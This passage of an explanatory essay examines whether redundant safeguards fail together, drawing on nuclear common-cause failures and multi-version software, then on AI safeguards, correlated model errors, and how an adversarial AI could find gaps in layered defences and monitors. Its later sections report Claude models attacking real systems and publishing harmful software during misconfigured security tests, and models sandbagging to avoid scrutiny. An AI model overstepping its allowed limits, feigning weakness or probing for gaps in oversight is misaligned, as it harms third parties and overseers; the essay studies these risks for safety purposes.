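Both columns contain 300 individual failures, but the hard situations concentrate them in fewer cases. There are more cases in which nothing fails, so a plan that needs all three parts to work succeeds 84.2 percent of the time instead of 72.9. There are also more cases in which all three parts fail, so a plan that needs only one working safeguard succeeds 94.9 percent of the time instead of 99.9. As with the chain and the bundle, positive correlation helps the first kind of plan and hurts the second. The effects go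 in these directions whenever the circumstances that make one part more likely to fail also make the others more likely to fail. A careless company, for example, is likely to have a weak filter, a weak monitor and weak security.

Many plans combine the two structures, so the effect of correlation depends on which parts fail together. Suppose there are two layers, each of which needs its own monitor and its own shutdown procedure, and every part works with probability 0.9. If all four parts are independent, at least one layer works 96.4 percent of the time. If each monitor always fails together with its own shutdown procedure, the figure rises to 99 percent, because either failure alone would have defeated that layer. If instead the two monitors always fail together, and so do the two shutdown procedures, the figure drops to 81 percent, the same as for a single layer with independent parts.

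## What engineering learned about failures with a shared cause

In nuclear plants and in software, redundant parts have failed together far more often than the product of their individual failure probabilities would suggest. Engineers use one model for events that disable several parts at once, and another for situations in which every part is more likely to fail.

### Fire and flood

In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing gaps where cables passed through a wall. They used a candle to look for air leaks, and the flame set fire to the foam sealant. The fire spread along the cables into the reactor building, burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The operators prevented a meltdown by lowering its pressure and pumping in water with equipment that wasn't part of those systems.

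The systems were meant to back each other up, but their power and control cables ran close together through the same spaces, so a single fire was the shared cause of failure. On a fault tree, a cable fire there would have been a minimal cut set with one member, like the logging software in the earlier example. In 1980 the NRC adopted rules requiring plants to separate or shield the cables of redundant shutdown systems.

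In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the power grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the site, which the operator had prepared for waves of about 6 meters. Only one of the plant's thirteen generators could still supply power. Without enough cooling, the cores of three reactors melted.

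The shared cause at Fukushima was the flood, which reached generators, electrical switchgear and backup batteries because so many of them were in low-lying rooms. The plant had two kinds of generator, some cooled by seawater and some by air. Two of the air-cooled ones escaped the water, but the flood destroyed the switchgear that distributed their electricity. Having two kinds of generator didn't help because both depended on equipment in flooded basements.

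### The beta-factor model

The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to account for shared causes in the mid-1970s. His *beta-factor model* divides the failures of each unit into two groups. A fraction, called beta, comes from causes that disable every redundant unit at once. The rest are independent. If each unit fails with probability Q, two units both fail with a probability of about

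βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose each unit fails 1 percent of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared. The shared causes then contribute 0.1 percent, and each unit fails on its own 0.9 percent of the time:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

Both units fail about 0.11 percent of the time, roughly eleven times as often as the 0.01 percent that multiplication gives. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared causes, so further units barely reduce it:

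| Number of redundant units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

With two units, halving the rate at which each fails on its own lowers the joint failure rate only from 0.108 to 0.102 percent. Halving the rate of shared causes lowers it to 0.058 percent.

The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, which is too pessimistic for a group of four pumps if most shared causes would disable only two. US nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed successors, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. One, the alpha factor model, sorts failure events by how many units each disables. If 95 out of 100 events in pairs of pumps disable one pump and 5 disable both, the alpha factor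 for two pumps is 0.05.

Real values can be much lower than the tenth in the example. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an alpha factor of about 1.1 percent for two pumps. About 2 percent of individual pump failures in a pair are therefore shared, because each joint event contains two failures. If each pump failed 1 percent of the time, both would fail about 0.03 percent of the time, which is still three times the 0.01 percent expected if the failures were independent.

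The same alpha factor varies with the cause of the failure. It is 1.5 percent for design errors, 1.9 percent for human errors and 3.5 percent for environmental causes such as heat, smoke or debris. The type of equipment also matters. Before analysts look at the data for a particular part, they start with an alpha factor two to three times the general one for strainers, which filter debris out of water, and 40 to 70 percent below it for pumps.

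### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software doesn't wear out, but it can have design faults. Every copy of a program has the same faults, so running a second copy doesn't protect against them. *N-version programming* tries to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Early estimates of these systems' reliability assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

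*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. (Leveson is the safety engineer who later criticized the Swiss cheese model.) Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. They produced 27 versions, and each had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

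The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where the expected number under independence was less than one. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and their result was far beyond the threshold for doing so.

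Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

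Having several versions still helped. On average, a single version failed about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. They also note that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single ones. The evidence therefore supports redundancy, but multiplying the versions' failure rates overstates its benefit.

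### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and thought the task was too small to allow much variety. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

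In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the thing to count is how often programs fail on the same inputs, not how many identical faults they share. Many of the faults that made their own programs fail together looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the code. Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programming teams less room to differ.

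A later study was better evidence than either side's arguments. Dave Eckhardt of the US space agency NASA led *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the team, which included one of their critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Both experiments used students and small programs, so neither can show how large the effect would be in a commercial aircraft. But no comparable test supported the critics' claim that better methods would restore independence.

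The question has returned because AI makes extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) points out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites two repeats of the experiment with AI coding agents that also found substantial joint failure.

### Why separate work is not enough

Even perfectly separate teams should not expect independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and define the difficulty of an input as the share of those programs that would fail on it. Call this share θ. If two people write programs without influencing each other, both programs fail on a given input with probability θ × θ. The probability of joint failure on a random input is the average of θ² over all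 inputs:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. The probability of joint failure is therefore at least the product of the two failure rates. It equals that product only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and each program fails on half of those but never on the others. Each program then fails 5 percent of the time, so multiplication gives a joint failure rate of 0.25 percent. But both programs can fail only on a hard input, where they do so with probability 0.5 × 0.5:

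0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

The joint failure rate is 2.5 percent, ten times the product. The formula gives the same answer, because the variance (0.0225) and the squared average (0.0025) add up to 0.025.

When hard inputs are rarer, both programs are more reliable, but multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they fail together by a larger factor. If only 1 percent of inputs are hard, each program fails 0.5 percent of the time. Both fail on 0.25 percent of inputs, which is 100 times the product of their failure rates. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence that the programs fail independently.

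Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a very reliable system might need. In one example, a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the goal is for the majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five versions are enough if failures are independent, but it takes seventeen with the range of difficulty they assumed. They had no real data on how difficulty varies, so these figures only illustrate how large the error from assuming independence could be.

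Extra versions can even make failure more likely if the system follows a majority vote. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a single version has a 60 percent chance of failing, but a majority vote has a 65 percent chance with three versions and 68 percent with five. If the system needed only one working version, extra ones would still help, because the chance that all three fail is only 22 percent.

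### Making the versions different on purpose

The two programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model come from the same population of possible programs, so the same inputs tend to be hard for both. A project could instead make its teams use different programming languages, algorithms or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If the two methods have difficulties θA and θB, then

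P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. Joint failures can therefore be rarer than they would be under independence. Suppose each method again has a tenth of inputs that it finds hard, and fails on half of them. Each version then fails 5 percent of the time, but the joint failure rate depends on how much the hard inputs overlap:

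| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same inputs) | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 0.25%, the same as for independent failures |
| None | 0% |

Even a partial difference helps, since halving the overlap halves the joint failure rate. A joint failure rate lower than independence would give is much harder to count on. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the experiment with 27 versions and a negative one in data from another experiment. But Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

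A different method can also be a bad choice if it is much less reliable. In the example, two versions written with method A both fail 2.5 percent of the time. If method B fails on 60 percent of the inputs that are hard for A, one version written with A and one written with B will both fail 3 percent of the time, even if other inputs are harder still for B.

Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Airbus used different versions of its flight software in the A320. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software engineers and system engineers. That communication helps them catch errors in the requirements that could affect every version. Both companies did, however, use different types of processor.

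### When joint failures are too rare to count

Both models show why multiplication goes wrong, but neither can supply a number for a particular system without data on joint failures. The beta-factor model requires knowing what share of failures have a common cause. Eckhardt and Lee's model requires knowing how difficulty varies, which takes many independently written programs to measure. Knight and Leveson had 27, but a real project may have two. As Littlewood and colleagues emphasize, the results are also averages over all the systems that people might have built, and the one they did build could be much better or worse.

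Testing the whole system avoids these problems, but it takes too long if the required failure rate is very low. To be 99 percent confident that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, engineers must see it handle about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure. For one in 10,000 they need about 46,000, and engineers completed a test of that size on the protection software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare that engineers usually aim for less than one in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take about 4.6 billion hours, or more than 500,000 years on one machine.

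Testing two units separately and multiplying their failure rates gives the joint failure rate only if the units fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, independence gives a joint rate of one in a million, and a few thousand tests of each unit seem to be enough. But if a tenth of their failures are shared, both units fail together about once in 10,000 demands. A thousand joint tests would probably show no joint failure in either case. That result would establish, with 95 percent confidence, only that the joint rate is below about 0.3 percent, a limit higher than the failure rate of either unit alone. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, and they consider the theoretical arguments for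 it too weak.

Even the nuclear industry, which has collected data from many plants for decades, is running short of joint failures to study. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures of the whole group of units fell from 25 to 2. The decline is presumably good for safety, but it makes the estimates harder to update, and Ma and colleagues think analysts may need a new method.

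A failure record also describes only the conditions in which people collected it. The software models assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, but an attacker could choose the hard inputs. In the example where a tenth of inputs are hard, an attacker who could identify them would defeat both programs 25 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent. Routine tests of the generators at Fukushima could not have shown how many would survive a flood. Engineers could have learned more by asking what would happen if water came over the seawall and checking which rooms contained the switchgear. That kind of inspection can reveal a shared cause before it produces a joint failure.

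## Do AI safeguards fail together?

Nobody has failure records for AI safeguards comparable to the decades of records that engineers have for nuclear pumps, so most of the evidence on whether safeguards fail together is indirect. Some of it is conceptual work on which conditions could defeat several techniques at once. The rest comes from experiments that count how often AI systems make the same mistakes, mostly on exam questions and programming tasks.

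### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai looked for overlapping weaknesses in seven techniques for aligning AI systems:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, guided by principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn the intended behavior without copying the supervisor's mistakes.
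- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, a stronger AI learns from the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

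They then considered seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Developers might refuse to accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that a technique brings. AI capabilities might become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. Models might learn early in training to fake good behavior, or several AI systems might collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more widely. Checking an answer might be no easier than producing it. A model that behaves well in training might behave dangerously in new situations.

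In this version of Dung and Mai's table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique, and a question mark means they found the answer unclear.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification | Number of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax too high | – | – | – | ? | – | yes | yes | 2 |
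| Extreme or sudden capabilities | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | ? | – | 4 |
| Early deception | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | 4 |
| Collusion | – | yes | yes | yes | – | ? | – | 3 |
| Misbehavior spreading from narrow training | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | 4 |
| Checking as hard as doing | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | 4 |
| Dangerous generalization | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | 6 |

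Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest to add to today's models, but all three share the same five failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on such techniques carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but their safety tax is high, so a company under competitive pressure may never use them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them.

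Dung and Mai also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a model that fakes good behavior, which representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering isn't vulnerable to collusion or sudden jumps in capability, which could defeat debate. They write that the pair prevents almost all the failure modes. According to their table, though, dangerous generalization, the most widely shared failure mode, could still defeat both. They knew of no state-of-the-art model that used debate, so it is an open question whether the two techniques work together.

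The paper's text doesn't always match its table. The text describes iterated amplification as prone to deception and collusion, and Scientist AI as vulnerable to extreme capabilities. Counting these weaknesses would raise the totals to five for deception, five for extreme capabilities and four for collusion. The discussion of the recommended pair also lists deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, although an earlier passage calls dangerous generalization a key weakness. These mismatches appear in both Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint and the July 2026 conference version.

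Developers could also keep some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely. A reserve method is a weaker backup than one already in use, because somebody must notice the problem in time and then be willing to switch. If the problem is deception, noticing it may be the harder step.

### A shared failure mode is not a measured correlation

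A "yes" in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Suppose dangerous generalization occurs in 20 percent of new models, and two techniques fail only in those models. If each technique fails independently in 10 percent of those models, both fail in 0.2 percent of all models. If each fails in all of those models, both fail in 20 percent. The table would look the same in either case, although joint failure is 100 times more common in the second.

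Techniques with different failure modes can also fail together. A sudden jump in capabilities could defeat one technique directly and another by making models better at deception.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the seven techniques. The table therefore can't show whether a monitor would catch problems that training missed, which is the kind of redundancy Google DeepMind's plan relies on.

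### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Developers often use one AI model to check another, which helps only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33 percent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models.

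Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so the models may agree partly because of how the questions are written. Whatever the reason, a checker that would give the same wrong answer will miss the error. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

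Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. An applicant needs only one firm's approval, just as only one of several redundant safeguards needs to work. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of that gap probably reflects justified agreement about weak applicants rather than shared error.

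Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 81 percent of the time and they would choose the same wrong answer about 0.3 percent of the time, so they would agree on 81.3 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.52. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

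Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged written answers by other models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51 percent.

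In weak-to-strong training, strong models also gained more from a weaker supervisor when the two made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results are correlations, and their measure of similarity covers only multiple-choice questions.

### Votes among AI-written programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

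Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. But the benefit depended on the group. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68 percent never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more often than the average single program, presumably because at least two of their programs shared a fault.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 224 problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They chose problems of moderate difficulty and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. A single remaining program passed every test for its problem 88 percent of the time, and a majority vote among five programs raised this to 91 percent. If the programs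 had failed independently, the vote would have reached roughly 95 percent.

| How the five programs were chosen | Share of the possible gain that voting achieved |
|---|---|
| From at least two different models | 44% |
| All from the same model | 24% |
| In at least two programming languages | 44% |
| All in the same programming language | 37% |

Varying the prompt made almost no difference. No mixture of models beat the best single model, which was right 98 percent of the time. In a majority vote, two weaker programs can overrule a stronger one.

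The benchmark for independence assumes that every test of a program is equally hard. Differences in difficulty can explain some of the joint failures, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found shared causes that the test results did not show. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the same basic mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

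The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. In the multiple-choice studies, they did. In the programming study, the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models, apparently because the strongest models avoided simple errors that weaker ones shared. The comparisons differed, however, because Goel and colleagues matched models of similar accuracy, while Nogueira and colleagues compared each model with partners of every strength. When Nogueira and colleagues paired strong models with each other, voting achieved only a moderate share of the possible gain. The multiple-choice studies used models from early 2025 or before, and the programming study left out the largest models, so these results don't establish how similar the mistakes of today's best models are.

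These experiments measure errors in ordinary tasks, which may not predict how safeguards fail. Ghanem suggests a more direct test, which divides the rate at which a checker misses flaws in the system it checks by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. If an AI reviewer misses 30 percent of the bugs in code from its own model family and 10 percent of the bugs that people planted, the ratio is 3. Independent failures would give a ratio of 1. Ghanem expects AI systems built on similar data to fail together when they write, defend and test the same software, but notes that nobody has yet measured this across all three jobs.

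### Safeguards that work in different ways

If similar checkers share blind spots, safeguards that work differently should be more effective together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports tests of layered checks on AI agents' actions, with no adversary adapting to the checks. Two AI judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while one judge combined with a fixed set of rules was equivalent to about 1.8 to 2.1.

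Another example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models from scratch to compare two ways of keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of models that anyone can download and modify. Data filtering removes text on sensitive topics before training, so the model never learns it. Circuit breaking is extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of such material. To test the models safely, the study used harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

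| Challenge | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trains the model further | Holds up well | Wears off quickly, even if the new text is harmless |
| Someone supplies the missing information | Doesn't help | Stops the model from using it |

Models with both measures were also more resistant than models with filtering alone in two other kinds of test, and did about as well in the rest. But no model withstood both challenges in the table at once. Each measure covers a threat that the other misses, so the two are only partly redundant.

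O'Brien and colleagues also tested a third measure, training models on deliberately false documents about the sensitive topics, and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about those topics, perhaps because the models learned enough biology from them to guess better.

Safeguards that look different may also work in similar ways. Goel and colleagues cite research on "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Its developers proposed it to complement training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that the two have much the same effect on a model's behavior.

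### When a simulation was really online

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model was instructed to find a secret hidden on a fictional target machine and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, and it found no others as severe in a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts. The company was assessing its own models, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

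Two safeguards should have backed each other up. A model without an internet connection could not have reached real systems, and a cautious model would have stopped once it found that it could reach them. The setup error removed the first safeguard. It also weakened the second by making the instructions false, which gave the models a reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the setup contributed to the models' behavior. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

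The setup weakened some models' caution more than others'. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the test network could reach it and it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented at least some of the harm.

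An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete copy. It stopped its attack when it realized its mistake. That may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

The setup error is a weaker explanation for Claude Mythos 5's behavior. The model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran the test from several points with clearer signs that the systems were real, but the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing. Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online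 in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection could not explain those actions.

The setup error was therefore only a partial common cause. It defeated the containment in every case and probably made some models less cautious, but Mythos 5 was not very cautious to begin with. In a later simulation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The task had no solution within the permitted limits, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. They do show why a model's caution has to be measured when containment has failed. Suppose containment fails in 1 percent of tests, and a model acts harmfully in 1 percent of ordinary tasks. Multiplying these rates gives harm in 1 of 10,000 tests. But if the model acts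 harmfully in 80 percent of the tests where containment has failed, the true figure is 80 in 10,000.

Other safeguards were missing because the test measured what the models could do in cyberattacks. Evaluators run such tests without a model's usual protective filters, so the models had fewer safeguards just when they were told to attack something. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It admits it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

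The company later checked whether other safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. New monitors that can block actions as they happen also caught this kind of behavior reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, although it was separate software, it relied on the model's own claim that the systems were simulated.

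Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is sealed, state which targets are allowed, and monitor tests as they run. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may mislead the model.

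## Threats that look for the gap, and risks that recur

The models in Anthropic's tests came across an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake. A system working against its developers would search for mistakes like that. It would also have many chances to find one, because the safeguards must hold for as long as people run powerful AI. For both reasons, safeguards that rarely fail in ordinary testing can still leave a high risk of disaster.

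### One situation in a thousand

Suppose a company's safeguards handle 999 of every 1,000 possible situations. If situations arise at random, the safeguards fail 0.1 percent of the time, but an adversary who knows which situation they can't handle and can bring it about will make them fail almost every time.

An accident model asks how often a random event gets past every layer. Against an adversary, what matters is whether any path past them exists. Extra layers help in both cases, but it takes many more of them to rule out every path. These figures assume that each layer misses a tenth of situations, independently of the others:

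| Layers | A random situation gets past them all | At least one of 1,000 situations does | At least one of a million does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The number of situations represents how many the adversary can think of and bring about. A more capable system has more options, so safeguards that were ample against one model could be inadequate against its successor, even if nobody has changed them.

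An adversary can also choose its moment. Suppose two safeguards are each out of action on 1 percent of days, independently of each other. A random event then has a 0.01 percent chance of falling on a day when both are out. An attacker who can tell when both are out, and who will wait up to ten years, has a 31 percent chance of getting such a day.

### The objection to nuclear-style analysis

AI developers borrowed defense in depth partly from nuclear safety, and some critics think the comparison is misleading. They think it hardly matters which safeguards tend to fail together by accident, because a capable AI system could cause safeguards to fail together that otherwise never would. Critics have raised this objection to Dung and Mai's comparison of techniques, although the failure modes it considers include deception and collusion by AI systems.

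Analysts of terrorism had a similar dispute years earlier. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the methods engineers developed for reactor accidents suit hazards that strike at random, such as tornadoes. Terrorists, by contrast, can investigate their options before they act, wait for better conditions, or avoid the attacks that the defender's analysis ranks as most likely.

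In one example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60 percent chance. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there from 1 million to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at either. A standard assessment predicts attack B, so the defender puts all the protection there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40 percent chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000.

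Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reach a related result about limited budgets. A defender facing chance events should spend money at the priority sites where it has the most effect, while one facing an adversary should spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

The nuclear industry also plans for attackers separately from random events. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* sets out a method in which governments assess who might attack and what those people could do, and operators design their security against such attackers. This makes the argument a good objection to using accident statistics alone, but AI developers could still learn from nuclear plants.

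Copying the security method would still be difficult, because developers would have to judge the abilities of a system that may be smarter than they are and might hide what it can do. In a reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite research in which models pretended to be less capable than they were in order to avoid closer scrutiny.

### Does the adversary know what it faces?

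Supporters of layered safeguards accept that a powerful enough misaligned system might defeat all of them at once, but they doubt that it would know how, because it would not know every safeguard it faced and, if developers were careful, could not find out without setting off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit the system's ability to defeat the others, for example by restricting its computing power.

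How much safety this ignorance adds depends on how reliably the alarms catch failed attempts. Suppose one of 1,000 options would get past the safeguards, but the system doesn't know which. It tries them one at a time until it succeeds or somebody catches it and shuts it down permanently.

| Chance of catching each failed attempt | Chance that the system gets through |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
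| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0% | 100% |

An adversary that doesn't know where the gap is does no better than a random event if developers catch every failed attempt, but it is only delayed if they catch none. This defense therefore needs secrecy, detection, and a response that ends the search. Shutting down one copy achieves little if other copies can continue from what it learned.

Secrecy is hard to maintain, since developers publish descriptions of their safeguards and train models on public text. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an opponent knows the design of their system, so they rely on keeping only a key secret. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by the security engineer Ross Anderson, describes the special processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, which few outsiders had examined. Banks had used them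 for about twenty years when researchers published the first attacks in 2000. Many more attacks soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Hiding a design also makes its flaws harder for friendly testers to find. Anderson proved that, under idealized assumptions, opening a system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally. Openness can also deter an attack. If Brown and Cox's attacker could learn in advance whether each plan would work, there would be a 28 percent chance that both would fail, and then the attacker would have no reason to try.

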